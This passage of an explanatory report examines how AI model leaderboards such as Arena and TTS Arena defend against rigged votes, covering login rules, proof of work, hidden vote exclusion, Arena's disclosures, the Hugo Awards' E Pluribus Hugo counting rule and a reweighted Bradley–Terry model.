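A high Λ suggests that a voter is copying the published table. If model A is really 20 points ahead of model B but the table puts B 20 points ahead, each vote for B over A multiplies Λ by about 1.12, and Λ reaches 100 after 40 such votes. If A is really 100 points ahead and the table puts B 100 points ahead, Λ reaches 100 after eight votes.

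More noise therefore exposes copiers faster but makes the leaderboard less accurate, and the paper's experiments showed both effects. If two models are 7 points apart, as the top two on Arena's text leaderboard were in November 2026, noise with a standard deviation of 5 points for each model would reverse their order about one time in six. It would reorder places three to ten even more often, because the gaps there were smaller. This is a large loss of accuracy to accept for catching some attackers when developers advertise first place and bettors stake money on it.

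The site would also have to stop releasing its full voting record, because anyone who had it could calculate the true ratings.

### A smaller board's rules

The English-language TTS Arena combines several of these defences. Voters sign in with an account from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the account must be at least 30 days old. Someone who decides to rig the board today must wait a month, unless they already have older accounts. The rule also excludes people who have just heard of Hugging Face and want to vote. The remaining voters probably work with AI and may like different voices from people who listen to audiobooks.

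Voters must listen to enough of both clips before they can choose, which makes each vote take longer. The voter's computer must also solve a small calculation, known as a proof of work, once per session and again if the voter's behaviour looks risky. One calculation is no burden, but thousands use up computing time.

Visitors may type their own sentences, but a vote counts only if the sentence came unchanged from the site's pool and nobody had used it before. A manipulator therefore cannot choose sentences that suit a favourite model, as someone could have done with Gulf Arabic on the Arabic board. But the ranking then shows only how well models read the sentences in the pool, which may not include the medical terms or foreign names a customer needs.

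TTS Arena also scores each vote for risk, based on its timing and on the voter's device and network. It records high-risk votes but secretly leaves them out of the ratings, so an attacker cannot tell which behaviour triggered the exclusion. When its check for coordinated accounts finds a suspicious group, the site removes the group's past votes and recalculates the leaderboard.

The site says none of this affects honest voting, but there are probably exceptions. Students who share a university network and like the same voice would fit the description of a coordinated group. Because the exclusion is secret, they would never learn of the mistake and could not appeal.

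According to TTS Arena, a new model needs 100 votes to appear on the leaderboard and carries a "Preliminary" label until it has 300. The calculation also pulls a model's rating towards the average while it has few votes, because a model that had won every battle would otherwise have an infinite rating.

Ranking models by the lower end of their error bars keeps new models from reaching the top by luck, but it is less effective against false votes. By the rule of thumb, a model with 300 battles has an error bar of ±39 points and one with 5,000 has ±10. To rank equally, the model with 300 battles needs a rating about 30 points higher. A manipulator could make up that difference with fewer than 30 added wins, while a developer who follows the rules and has an equally good model must wait for thousands of honest votes.

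### What Arena discloses

Arena's published rules contain much less about preventing false votes. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), Arena explains how it lists, tests and selects models but does not mention login, CAPTCHAs, per-user limits or coordinated voting. An earlier policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, named Sybil attacks as a concern and announced plans for statistical checks and an optional login. *Exploring and Mitigating*, written with Arena staff, reported in 2025 that the site already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and was adding login and another CAPTCHA.

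Some of these protections may well be stronger today, since Arena has far more money than it had then. Outsiders cannot tell, because Arena does not explain in its changelog how unusual a voter must be to trigger the filter against anomalous voting. When Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, it reported minimal changes in the rankings but said that models and boards with few votes could shift more.

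The site used to be more open. In 2024 its operators promised to publish their method for identifying anomalous users so that others could reproduce the analysis (LMSYS, 2024). In an earlier policy, LMArena promised that from July 2025 it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could recalculate it. Under the current policy, it promises only "a fraction of the data". Arena maintains that anyone can still audit the leaderboard with that data and its published code. Outsiders can check the method that way, but they cannot reproduce the full ranking or search all the votes for a suspicious group.

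Sites have good reason to keep some details secret, because an attacker who knows a filter's exact threshold can stay just below it. But secrecy also hides mistakes, and Arena earns money from some of the companies it ranks. A site could publish how many votes it removed for and against each model without revealing its thresholds. Arena's changelog gives overall percentages for two filters but no figures for individual models.

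Small boards need better protection than Arena, because a few dozen votes can change their rankings, but they have little money and little data. The Arabic TTS Arena's 6,622 votes covered at least 15 models, an average of at most 63 votes per pair. That is a weak basis for estimating how honest listeners choose, especially if their preferences vary by dialect. Borrowing another site's login, as TTS Arena does, is cheap, but it gives that site some control over who may vote.

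### Counting nominations differently

A change in the counting rule can reduce the power of organised votes without requiring anyone to decide which votes are false. After the slates of 2015, the science-fiction fans who run the Hugo Awards approved such a change at that year's convention by 186 votes to 62. They ratified the new rule, nicknamed E Pluribus Hugo ("out of many, a Hugo"), in 2016 and have used it since 2017.

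Members still nominate up to five works. The Hugo Awards' *Understanding the Nominations Tallying* explains how the administrators count the nominations. They give each ballot one point, divided equally among the works it names. In each round, they compare the two works with the fewest points and eliminate the one with fewer nominations. They then divide the point from each ballot that named the eliminated work among that ballot's remaining choices. The rounds continue until six finalists remain.

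An invented contest with three finalists shows the effect. Of 100 voters, 40 support a slate of X, Y and Z: 38 nominate all three, one nominates X and Y, and one nominates only X. Of the other 60, 35 nominate A and 25 nominate B, and each also nominates a second work that nobody else names.

| | A | B | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 35 | 25 | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| Points at the start | 17.5 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
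| Points after the works with one nomination go | 35 | 25 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Points after Z goes | 35 | 25 | 20.5 | 19.5 | – |
| Points after Y goes | 35 | 25 | 40 | – | – |

Under the old rule, X, Y and Z would have taken all three places because they had the most nominations. Under the new one, the slate's works share the same voters' points, so they fall to the bottom together and eliminate each other, leaving A, B and X as the finalists. The blogger kjn, in *Grokking E Pluribus Hugo*, describes the aim as choosing the set of works that makes the most voters happy, where a voter is happy if a work they nominated reaches the final ballot.

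Quinn and Schneier, who helped design the rule, tested it on the real 2015 ballots. Under it, the slates would have lost one finalist in each of six categories and two in each of two others, so every category would have had at least one finalist from outside the slates. The improvement is modest because slate supporters made up a large share of voters.

Their simulations with the 2014 ballots show a larger effect on complete takeovers. To fill all five places, a fully disciplined bloc needed 54% of voters under the new rule, up from 19%. For every 1,000 honest voters, that means about 1,170 members instead of 235. Quinn and Schneier also argue that a bloc with no tastes in common with other voters could gain at most one extra place by dividing its votes cleverly. It would need to know the other works' totals in advance to do so.

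The first real test came in 2017, when Theodore Beale, whose slate had taken more than 60 places the year before, recommended only 22 entries, mostly one per category. File 770's *Will E Pluribus Hugo Survive Re-Ratification?* (2022) reports that 16 of these had enough nominations to reach the final ballot, and 11 remained after the administrators removed ineligible ones. Beale attributed the change in strategy to the new rule. This is good evidence that the rule discouraged full slates, but it doesn't show how many places a full slate would have won in 2017. The awards had also moved from five finalists to six, which made a clean sweep harder under any counting rule.

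Nicholas Whyte, who administered the 2017 awards, concluded that the rule made it much harder for a slate to place more than one entry. It also made it somewhat easier for a work to reach the ballot if many of its supporters nominated nothing else. Many fans see no harm in this, because a devoted readership can get one favourite on the ballot without organising a slate.

The rule has other drawbacks for honest voters. It cannot distinguish a slate from people who happen to like the same books, so when readers share several favourites, those books may eliminate each other. It is also harder to explain than "the most nominations win". One former administrator commented on the File 770 article that nobody could check the results by hand, and gave this as a reason for retiring. Others replied that a manual count is possible but slow, and that the software is open to inspection. The Hugo Awards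 also publish the last ten rounds of each count.

The fans had set the rule to expire in 2022 unless they renewed it. It was still in use in 2025, according to Seattle Worldcon's *General Voting Information (Closed)*.

### Reweighting the Bradley–Terry model

Fleisig and colleagues propose a change to the Bradley–Terry model that would make strategic nomination less effective. In the usual calculation, a win counts the same whichever model achieves it. The researchers instead begin by ranking all the models by their win rates in direct comparisons. They then give wins by the model in place r the weight

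w = (1 − β) + β/r

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the change. At β = 0 every win has a weight of 1, as in the usual model. At β = 0.75, wins by the first-placed model have a weight of 1, wins by the second-placed model 0.625, and wins by the fiftieth 0.265.

The researchers tested several settings on their data for 55 models. The last column shows how many of the 1,485 pairs of models changed order, calculated from the researchers' measure of agreement with the usual ranking.

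| β | Largest gain from nomination | Average of each model's best gain | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | about 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 places | 2.63 places | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | about 40 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | about 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. It therefore prevents the largest jumps but still allows small ones. A setting of 0.5 looks at least as good, because it lowers both the largest and the average gain and reorders half as many pairs. At full strength, the new weights make things worse for the typical model and change the honest ranking a lot. All these results come from one set of votes, and the researchers have not yet tested the weights against false votes.

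A site could also refuse to list many similar models at once. This is easier to explain, but it would keep out some versions that customers want to compare.

The researchers suggest countering strategic prompting by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that thousands of extra questions in Hungarian could not dominate the ranking. They also outline a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which repeated, similar battles have less and less effect, but have not tested it.

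Giving each language equal weight would create a new weak point. If a leaderboard had 90,000 votes on English prompts and 100 on Hungarian ones, each Hungarian vote would count 900 times as much as an English one. A manipulator could change the overall ranking by adding a few dozen votes to the smallest group.
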